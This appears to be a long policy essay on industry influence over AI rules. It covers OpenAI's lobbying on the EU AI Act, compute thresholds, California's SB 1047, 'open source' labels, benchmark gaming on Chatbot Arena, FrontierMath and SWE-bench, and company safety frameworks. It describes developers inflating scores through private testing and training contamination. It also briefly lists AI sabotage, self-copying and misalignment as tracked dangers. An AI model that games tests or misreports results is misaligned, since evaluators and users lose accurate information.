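In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page paper on the draft Act. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME magazine, with records of the company's meetings, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. OpenAI wrote that its language model GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself. It said it already reviewed customers' applications and restricted dangerous uses, and feared that the draft would make all its general-purpose systems high-risk by default.

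The draft exempted a general-purpose provider that ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the provider had "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse. OpenAI rightly objected that this would reward companies for not looking for misuse. It proposed to exempt providers that ruled out high-risk uses, checked regularly for misuse and took reasonable steps against it. This was a better incentive, but OpenAI said it was already doing these things. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's paper for Perrigo as "trust us to self-regulate".

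| OpenAI's request | Final Act | Link between them |
|---|---|---|
| Drop a clause making realistic text and image generators high-risk, and rely on the transparency rules | No such clause; providers must mark generated output so that machines can detect it | The text followed the request, but others wanted it too |
| Leave out tools that only help people write job descriptions or exam questions | Article 6(3) exempts narrow and preparatory tasks | The text followed the request in different words |
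| Exempt general-purpose providers that exclude high-risk uses and manage misuse | No such exemption; separate duties for general-purpose models | Not adopted |
| Require no new assessment after changes made for safety | Changes escape only if the provider planned them in its first assessment | Resemblance only; the 2021 draft already excused planned changes to systems that keep learning |
| Let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list | The Commission can do so under set conditions | OpenAI was supporting a proposal from July 2022 |

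Perrigo compared the requests with the version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, a year before the final law. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights said of the deleted clause on generative AI, "They got what they asked for." The timing is consistent with OpenAI's influence, but the clause had other opponents. *Byte by byte* (2023), a study by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory based partly on internal documents, reports that in March 2023, six months after OpenAI's paper, Parliament's two lead negotiators still wanted to classify ChatGPT-like systems as high-risk. A conservative member complained that this would catch many harmless activities. The complaint had merit, since the 2022 clause covered any text that a person might mistake for human writing, which could include a birthday poem.

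The exemption for tools that merely assist is the closest match to OpenAI's paper. Three months after the paper, the Council, which represents the member governments, adopted a position that excused systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Leufer thought the exemption met OpenAI's wishes very well. But the final list covers recruitment in general instead of using OpenAI's narrower wording on employment. OpenAI told Perrigo that it had commented at policymakers' request and that the Act had changed a great deal since then. No published record shows that an official copied from the paper.

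### How the line came to be 10^25

General-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, entered the Act in stages. Kutterer traces the drafts through the Council's presidency, which rotates among member states every six months. Slovenia excluded general-purpose systems in 2021. France included them for high-risk uses the next year, and the Czech presidency left the details for later. The Council settled its position days after ChatGPT appeared. In June 2023 Parliament went further and proposed duties for all "foundation models", its name for models that others can adapt to many tasks. Developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts.

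Companies wanted the duties to fall on whoever used a model for a risky purpose. Google told governments that the law should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only when deployed for high-risk purposes. Microsoft asked them to remove the references to independent experts. Meta sent them a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of provisions. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 185 of the 277 meetings on AI that members of the Parliament registered in 2023 were with companies or trade associations. For senior Commission officials, the figure was 84 of 97. These counts measure access, but not what the companies and associations achieved with it.

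In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on foundation models. According to TechInformed, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI, not in the technology, and they objected to "un-tested norms". They proposed codes of conduct instead, which would carry no sanctions at first (Euractiv, 2023). Developers would also publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias studies, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules*.

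Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the change of course to pressure from the countries' own AI companies. The best-known was Mistral, a Paris startup that had launched in May. The French government had high hopes for it. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised Mistral from its founding, wrote that the proposed rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate compliance costs and liability.

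The negotiators kept binding duties but divided the models into two tiers. Two drafts written eight days apart show the bargaining: an annex to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) and the leaked *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023).

| | November 28 | December 6 |
|---|---|---|
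| Training compute that puts a model in the upper tier | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | A separate sign of systemic risk | No longer in the main rule |
| Developer must evaluate the model | Every general-purpose model | Upper tier only |
| Developer must attack its own model to find weaknesses | Not listed | Upper tier only |
| Open-source models below the line | A question for governments | Exempt from most duties |

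Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the leading model, at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the November line would have missed it and probably every other model on the market. The December line covered GPT-4 but relieved developers of models below 10^25 FLOP of the duty to evaluate them. Compared with the November draft, this was worse for large American developers and better for smaller European ones. France may have wanted this result, or negotiators may simply have been resolving a disagreement about which models were dangerous.

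Kutterer reports that negotiators discussed compute thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26 operations. The idea of a compute threshold came from AI governance researchers. A widely read July 2023 paper, co-written by employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave 10^26 as an example, and a US executive order used the same number that October. The European Commission says the 10^25 threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models, which only a handful of companies were making.

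Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, doubted that the group would stay so small. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), he estimated that reaching the European line cost around $10 million, compared with $100 million for 10^26. He wrote that many companies had already spent $10 million on a training run, and guessed that Mistral's newest model was over the line. The Commission estimated the cost at tens of millions of euros, but the difference hardly affects Clark's prediction, because a fixed compute line gets cheaper to cross every year. In April 2026, Bertuzzi predicted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would pass the European line within months.

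By contrast, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) called the duties for models below the line toothless in a statement on the deal. He argued that even models trained with 10^24 FLOP pose safety and cybersecurity risks that self-regulation can't handle. The three governments got their codes of conduct, but Agence Europe reported that these became a way to comply with the upper tier's binding rules, not a replacement for them.

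### California's $100 million model

SB 1047 concerned a much smaller group of models. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models so advanced that none were yet known to exist. A "covered model" was one trained using more than 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. The bill required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan and to hire auditors.

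An earlier version also covered models that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. That clause came closer to measuring ability. But startups and their investors feared that it would cover ever cheaper models as training methods improved, and later versions replaced it with the cost test.

Because a model had to meet both the compute and cost conditions, falling prices would have narrowed the category. The 10,000 chips that reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days would need about 290 days, or 69 million chip-hours, to reach 10^26. At a hypothetical price of $2 an hour, this run would cost $139 million and the bill would cover the model. At $1.40 an hour, it would cost $97 million and the bill would not cover the model, even though it would be equally capable.

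Anthropic expected the bill to cover its own models and did not ask for a higher threshold. In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly that it would support the bill only with substantial changes. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew the best safety practices, so the state should not prescribe them or sue before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to publish their own safety plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. It also asked the legislature to drop a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to let another agency raise, but not lower, the compute and cost threshold.

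Only one of Anthropic's requests directly concerned which models SB 1047 covered. It dealt with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, and with when the result counts as a new model with a new responsible developer. Anthropic proposed a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The final bill used $10 million plus a minimum amount of compute, according to Perkins Coie's *Implications of California Governor Newsom's Veto of AI Safety Bill SB 1047* (2024). If a company spent $50 million fine-tuning a $1 billion model, Anthropic's rule would not have counted the result as a new model, because the threshold would have been $100 million. The final bill could have counted it, if the fine-tuning used enough compute.

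An Assembly committee amended the bill three weeks after the letter. In a second letter, to Newsom, Anthropic described the amended bill as about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version.

- The legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division and greatly narrowed the state's power to act before harm occurred.
- It kept the checks on customers of large cloud providers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents and the broad protection for whistleblowers, all of which Anthropic had wanted to remove or change.
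- It gave some of the division's powers to another agency, which could set binding requirements for auditors.

Anthropic now thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI preferred federal rules, and Meta warned that liability would discourage open releases. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added flexibility and clarity but still found substantial problems with how the bill worked.

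Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it put strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

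This is a reasonable criticism of the proxy, and Hacker had said something similar about Europe. But Hacker concluded that smaller models needed stronger rules, while Newsom's veto kept the bill's rules from applying even to large ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have been less likely to sign a bill with a lower size threshold. That seems right, because a governor worried about smaller models could have signed this bill and asked for another to cover them. Newsom's objection about where models are used is harder to dismiss, but a safety plan for a model that could help someone build a weapon has to begin with the developer, before anyone knows who will use it.

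### What "open source" means

"Open source" has had a fairly stable meaning for software since 1998, when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit, began maintaining a definition. Under that definition, anyone may use, study, change and share the program for any purpose. An AI model is harder to classify because its behavior comes from numerical weights and training data as well as code. When Kutterer reviewed the EU deal, several organizations were still working on a definition of open-source AI, and developers called very different kinds of release "open".

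Meta published the weights of its Llama models and called the models open source. It argued that open models spread the benefits of AI more widely and are safer because more people can examine them. But Llama's license barred some uses, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI) published a definition that Llama did not meet. The definition required the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, with no limits on use. Meta replied that there was no single definition of open-source AI and that older definitions did not fit today's models. Some open-source developers criticized the OSI for not requiring the training data itself.

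Meta's restriction on very large companies affected only a few rivals, so for most developers Llama was open in practice. The "open" label also had legal value because the AI Act exempts a general-purpose model from some documentation duties if its weights are public and its license allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. In 2024 it was unclear whether a license with exceptions like Llama's was enough. The Commission addressed that question in its 2025 guidelines.

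The exemption does not cover models in the upper tier. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, so the label could not exempt that model. The 70-billion-parameter version needed roughly 6 × 10^24 FLOP and could benefit. Meta would still have to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy, so the exemption is less valuable than one might expect from the argument over it.

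### Who moved the definitions?

Both laws had a stated public interest. The AI Act was meant to protect safety and fundamental rights, and SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes. The other two parts of the three-part test give different results for different definitions.

Article 6(3) is the part of the European law most likely to be a result of capture. Its exemption narrowed a category that had covered every system for a listed use, after companies asked for something like it. But the exemption may not go against the public interest, since a tool that reformats job applications probably threatens nobody's rights. The case for capture would be much stronger with evidence that providers of harmful systems were using the exemption to avoid their duties.

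The companies bound by the 10^25 threshold did not capture it, since it became stricter while they and three large governments were pushing the other way. There is a stronger case for capture in the law's lack of a duty to involve independent experts. Parliament had proposed that duty, Microsoft asked for its removal, and the final law lets developers evaluate their own models. But the US government had also asked for a weaker version, and no published records show whose argument persuaded the negotiators. If industry pressure was decisive, the capture was weak, because the evaluations are still compulsory.

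There is stronger evidence that Anthropic's letter changed the California bill than that OpenAI's paper changed the European law, since several of the letter's specific requests became bill text within weeks. Those changes mostly affected the duties and barely altered the category. They may also have improved the bill, if Anthropic was right that officials did not yet know which safety practices worked. The veto gave the bill's opponents what they wanted, and Newsom mentioned in his veto message that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. That suggests a motive but doesn't show that the companies caused the decision. A critic would need records of what the companies told his office, and how he weighed it, to call the veto capture.

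Meta's use of "open source" is category work in Ozcan and Gurses's sense, but it doesn't explain how the legal exemption arose. The negotiators wrote the exemption's wording ten months before the OSI finished its definition, so Meta had no agreed standard to weaken.

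## AI benchmarks and leaderboards, 2023 to 2026

California's legislators dropped the benchmark clause from SB 1047, but people still use benchmarks for much of the everyday sorting of AI models. Developers quote scores when they launch a model, and buyers and journalists consult leaderboards, which publicly rank models by score. AI developers have paid for, revised or had special access to several of the best-known benchmarks.

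### What a benchmark's maker decides

A benchmark's maker chooses the tasks, the scoring, the difficulty, who may see the questions and when to retire the test. Any of these choices can change a model's rank while the model stays the same.

The choice of tasks can favor some models over others, even without bad intent. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Its organizers kept only questions that five chosen models got wrong, so those five started near zero, while a new model of the same ability would probably have answered some correctly.

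Scoring conditions can matter even more. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the higher figure. Both figures are accurate, and the higher one may be closer to how customers use the model, but comparing it with a rival's score under the stricter conditions would be unfair. Cigarette tar readings similarly depended on the test settings.

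A model that has seen a benchmark's questions and answers in training can repeat them from memory, a problem researchers call contamination. Keeping the questions secret reduces that risk, but Wohnig and colleagues point out that it also gives the curator sole control over who takes the test, what it contains and how to score it.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started Chatbot Arena in 2023. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale, a model with a 10-point lead over another would win about 51.4 percent of the votes between them. Few users would notice that difference, but it can decide which developer can claim first place.

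*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It reported three kinds of unequal treatment.

- Some developers tested many versions of a model privately and published only the score they liked. Meta had 27 unnamed versions on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the leaderboard for images. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic labs.
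- The large developers received more of the visitors' requests and votes, which are useful for training. OpenAI got an estimated 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together got 29.7 percent.
- The site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without announcing it, and officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models made up 64 percent of those it had quietly dropped.

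To test how much leaderboard data helps, the researchers trained models on a fixed amount of material and increased the share of leaderboard data from zero to 70 percent. The models' win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test that resembles the leaderboard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while results on other tasks improved little. A developer could apparently use the data to raise a model's leaderboard score without making the model much better in general. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. This is a good reason to doubt the size of the gain, but a weaker reason to doubt that leaderboard data helps.

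Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI developer whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after asking the organizers why one of those models appeared so rarely.

### Publishing only the best of ten

Suppose a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model. Each score is the true score plus random error, because different visitors vote on each version. If the errors follow a bell curve, any one version has a 16 percent chance of scoring more than one standard deviation too high. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is about 82 percent. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations too high.

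| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score, in standard deviations | In points, if one standard deviation is 5 points | In points, if it is 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 22 |

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to the live LMArena site. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were around 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, as LMArena pointed out in its reply. But a developer that can hide the lower score still benefits from a gap of that size.

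LMArena calculated that 50 private tests with 3,000 votes would raise the best score by about 11 points, which matches the table for a standard deviation of 5. The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* produced much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 for twenty in another. The gains also depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which LMArena says the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena has the better argument about how much luck alone inflates scores.

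Developers can also gain by selecting among versions that really differ, and fresh votes won't remove that gain. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but that is true only to the extent that voters' preferences track quality. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customized to appeal to human voters, and LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results were "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

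### The leaderboard's reply and what it changed

LMArena denied that it had a secret policy or favored large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many versions as the system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and in April of that year Willison (2024) quoted a passage that allowed anonymous testing. The passage doesn't mention testing many versions at once, and LMArena promised in its reply to say explicitly that this was allowed. Other developers could therefore have known about private testing without guessing its scale.

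Part of the dispute was also about which models count as open. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9 percent and accused the researchers of reporting about 9 percent. The lower figure covers only fully open-source models. The researchers' total rises to 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's figure, when it includes models with public weights that are not fully open source.

The operator has since shortened its name to Arena. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses some of the criticism. A model that went through anonymous testing now carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release, and a public list records every retired model. New votes gradually reduce any inflation caused by lucky early results. If the best of ten versions starts 8 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 votes would cut the inflation to about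 4 points, and 27,000 additional votes would cut it to below 1. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the inflation at once.

Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish every private result and to set a strict limit on how many versions a developer could test, such as three at a time, but Arena did neither. Developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Arena is now more open about its methods, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* explains a late-2026 change to one score for AI agents that moved many models up or down.

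Arena also has more revenue at risk now. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that it reached $100 million in annualized revenue eight months after it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*, by Roof and Drew, names OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft among the customers. Angelopoulos, the chief executive, calls the site "free and independent" in *$100M in eight months*. The revenue helps keep the site free, but it also means that companies on the leaderboard pay the organization that ranks them. A strict limit on private tests might cost Arena some of their business.

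### Who could see the FrontierMath answers

FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that can take a specialist hours or days to solve. The research group Epoch AI announced it in November 2024. The next month, OpenAI advertised a record score for its o3 model, and Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI disclosed the rest of the terms of its FrontierMath agreement with OpenAI only after contributors and researchers complained. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was arranging to withhold. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, but many didn't know. Epoch said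 in a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems.

OpenAI ran the evaluation of o3 itself. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test with the withheld problems. Epoch's later results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different subset of the problems.

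The withheld solutions made it possible to check for an unfair advantage. If OpenAI had trained on the answers it owned, its models should do much better on those problems than on the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. OpenAI also paid for Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems.

| | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where Epoch withheld it |
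|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

Neither difference is statistically significant, and the one in Tier 4 is in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a similar pattern for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5 Pro, which solved eight problems, five of them from the withheld set. These results are good evidence against wholesale memorization, but they can't exclude a small advantage. With only 53 withheld problems in the lower tiers, a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be chance. OpenAI could also have learned what kinds of problem the benchmark favored without training on any answers.

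Secrecy may also have kept many errors in FrontierMath from being caught sooner, because outside researchers could not read the problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

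Three months later, the hardest tier, Tier 4, had little left to measure. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on it, which matches 40 of the 41 private problems, up from a best score of about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025. Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved, according to henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

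Epoch's newer benchmark avoids the dispute over answers because it uses open problems, which have no known solutions for a sponsor to see early. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests whether a model can use Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, to prove or disprove 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Astra scored 3 percent. Somebody still has to choose the problems, and in this case Bloom chose the 68 from 652.

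### A coding test and the "safety" label

OpenAI was more directly involved in creating SWE-bench Verified. The original SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton introduced in 2023, gives a model a real bug report from a software project and runs the project's tests on the model's fix. Some reports were too vague to act on, and some tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review a sample of the tasks and, with the benchmark's creators, published 500 that passed. AI developers soon quoted scores on this version in nearly every major launch.

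In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting those scores and advised other developers to stop too. It had audited 138 tasks that its models often failed and found flawed tests in about 59 percent of them. It also found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks or solutions. Branford and Kraft mention a subtler suspicion, that developers picked training examples closely resembling the benchmark tasks.

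The 59 percent figure doesn't apply to all 500 tasks, because OpenAI audited the ones most likely to be faulty. Even so, at least 82 tasks, or 16 percent of the benchmark, were flawed. A model that wrote correct fixes but had never seen the tasks might have struggled to score much above 84 percent. Retiring the test was therefore reasonable. A developer could also find it convenient to retire a test on which its rivals do well, so it helped that OpenAI published its reasons.

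A test's label can misrepresent what it measures. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren, Basart and colleagues, examined whether benchmarks presented as safety tests measured anything apart from general ability. The researchers combined each model's results on ordinary ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely its safety results followed that score. They followed it closely on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and on a test of moral judgment. A developer could improve its results on such tests by training a bigger model, and so report progress on safety without doing any safety research. Other tests did separate safety from general ability, and on one that measured hazardous knowledge, more capable models appeared less safe.

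A test whose scores closely track ability is a poor way to credit safety work, though it can still be useful, since users benefit from truthful answers whatever produced them. The models date from 2024 and the exact correlations have probably changed, but it is still sensible to check for a correlation with ability before calling anything a safety benchmark.

### How scores lose information

FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified both lost much of their value within about two years. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a simple model of why this happens. They write a model's score as

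s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ is systematic bias, such as the boost from leaked questions, and ε is random noise. B is the benchmark's validity, and as it falls, the noise grows.

If two models truly differ by 5 points and each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 4, the benchmark will rank them correctly about 81 percent of the time. If the noise doubles, that falls to about 67 percent. Repeating the test many times would reduce the noise but not any bias in the scores.

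B depends on the individual questions. A question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models, and least informative when every model solves it or none does. Leaks reduce its value further. Results on Tier 4 of FrontierMath went from nearly all failures to nearly all successes in 14 months.

Esposito and Zhang conclude that useful questions get more expensive as models improve, because fewer experts can write them. As evidence, they show that at micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI work, the pay premium was 28 percentage points higher for professionals on the hardest tasks than for those on the easiest. This shows that hard tasks pay more at a company with a commercial interest in the scarcity of experts, but not what a good benchmark costs. Mathematicians had already posed the 68 Erdős problems, and a computer checks the answers, so at least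 in mathematics the cost may not rise as Esposito and Zhang predict.

The same paper extends its model to include capture, in which a firm spends effort influencing which questions a benchmark includes or how much each one counts. A firm gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when the benchmark's maker is easier to influence. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence that any firm has done this, but it suggests looking for capture where those conditions hold. If laws begin to rely on a benchmark, for example, firms will have more incentive to shape it.

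Keeping benchmark questions secret is the usual remedy for gaming. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this remedy in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, using a simulation of six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, funders, news media and a regulator, with language models playing some of the organizations. Developers can invest in what the benchmarks reward or in what customers need. The researchers measured the gap between a model's score and how well it satisfied the customers whose needs best matched the test.

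Keeping the questions private narrowed that gap on most benchmarks but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the hidden questions rewarded. Secrecy stops developers from preparing for specific questions, but it can't help if the benchmark measures the wrong things. Dave and colleagues built a mismatch between benchmarks and customers' needs into the simulation, which they describe as a source of hypotheses, so its results don't show how large the effect is in the real market.

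Branford and Kraft think a focus on benchmark gaming misses much of the harm. They draw on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary practices can add up to an injustice even when each person's conduct is defensible. Companies with the most money can compete hardest for top scores, and those scores bring prestige, trust and influence that help them stay ahead. Smaller labs lose out, as do users whom popular tests overlook. Branford and Kraft also cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, in which more than half either used a contested definition of what they measured or had no definition.

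They go further on FrontierMath, calling it a scandal that undermined the conditions for trustworthy benchmarking. The secrecy deserved criticism, but later results on withheld problems suggest that it affected the scores less than that verdict implies. Their structural argument is more useful here because it explains how benchmarks could come to favor large developers without anyone capturing them.

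### Why developers make tests anyway

Good benchmarks are expensive, and most of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for them. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts that private makers will therefore invest too little. If better questions cost $2 million and are worth $10 million to society, but the maker can collect only 10 percent of that, it will not write them. Knowing where its models fail may be worth enough to a large AI developer that it will pay for the questions. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI.

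Developers also have expertise and access that outsiders lack. OpenAI gave Epoch technical help as well as money, and its engineers were in a good position to notice when a coding test marked a correct answer wrong. Outsiders can test a model before release only if its developer lets them, as OpenAI did when Epoch evaluated GPT-5.4.

These are good reasons to let developers pay for tests and advise on them, but much weaker reasons to let a developer own the answers, see them when its competitors can't, or decide when the public learns who paid. Epoch could probably have insisted on disclosure from the start without losing OpenAI's expertise, though it might have lost the funding.

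### Has anyone captured a benchmark?

Most benchmarks have no statutory basis, so the public interest used in the three-part test has to come from what their makers promised. Epoch promised to help the public measure AI accurately, and LMArena promised truthful and scientific evaluation.

OpenAI shaped SWE-bench Verified more directly than any other test in this section, yet the evidence of capture is weakest here. OpenAI's review served the benchmark's purpose by removing bad tasks, and the company later published evidence against its own product.

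In the case of FrontierMath, the contract links OpenAI to the late disclosure, so there is little doubt that industry acted. It is harder to show that the benchmark shifted in OpenAI's favor. The concealment ended within months, and although OpenAI has kept its exclusive access, results on the withheld problems don't clearly show that this access raised its scores. This was a serious conflict of interest, and it would be capture if OpenAI had used its ownership to influence which problems Epoch included or when Epoch retired them.

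Chatbot Arena comes closest to capture. It let some developers publish only their best result, which made the ranking less fair, and its operator has only partly corrected this. Developers clearly took advantage of the practice, but it isn't clear that they caused it. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies. Arena's paid service can't be the original cause, because it started after the period they studied. If those concessions were decisive, this was weak capture, since the ranking still separates strong models from poor ones. The case for capture would be much stronger if messages showed a large developer asking for private tests on terms that others didn't get.

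## Danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, 2023 to 2026

AI developers also use tests to decide whether their own models have become dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards. Anthropic published the first set in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. Each company writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have reached them, and can revise them, so it may be tempted to move a threshold that a new model is about to cross.

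### How a safety framework works

A framework links a danger to a response. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) treats known chemical and biological weapons roughly as follows.

1. The danger is that somebody uses a model to make a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use one.
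3. Anthropic's staff, sometimes with outside experts, test how much help the model gives.
4. If the model is over the threshold, filters block dangerous requests, Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around the filters, and it guards the model's files against theft.

A model could cross a threshold between two rounds of tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) addresses this with "alert thresholds", which a model should reach before it becomes dangerous. When a model reaches one, Google examines it more closely and plans a response. If Google finds that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold. That makes sense if the alert came too early, but the people who decide work for the company that wants to release the model.

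### First versions and current ones

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Dangers in the first version | Catastrophic misuse, especially weapons; early ability to survive and copy itself | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI research |
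| Added since | Novel weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research | None wholly new | Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; misalignment; lower "tracked" levels |
| Dropped | Self-copying | Persuasion; nuclear and radiological weapons | Autonomy as a separate area |
| Reworded | Novel weapons; automated research | Autonomy, now "self-improvement" | Critical levels, to pick out the gravest threats |
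| Depends on rivals | The promise to delay | How strict the safeguards are | How much risk is acceptable |

OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but when OpenAI published a separate document on its legal duties in May 2026, it still called the framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, which Mowshowitz finds odd (*Anthropic Risk Report*).

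The biggest change concerns what a company must do once a model crosses a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had promised in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. A rewrite in February 2026 made that promise conditional. Anthropic now commits to delay a model that crosses its automated-research threshold in two situations:

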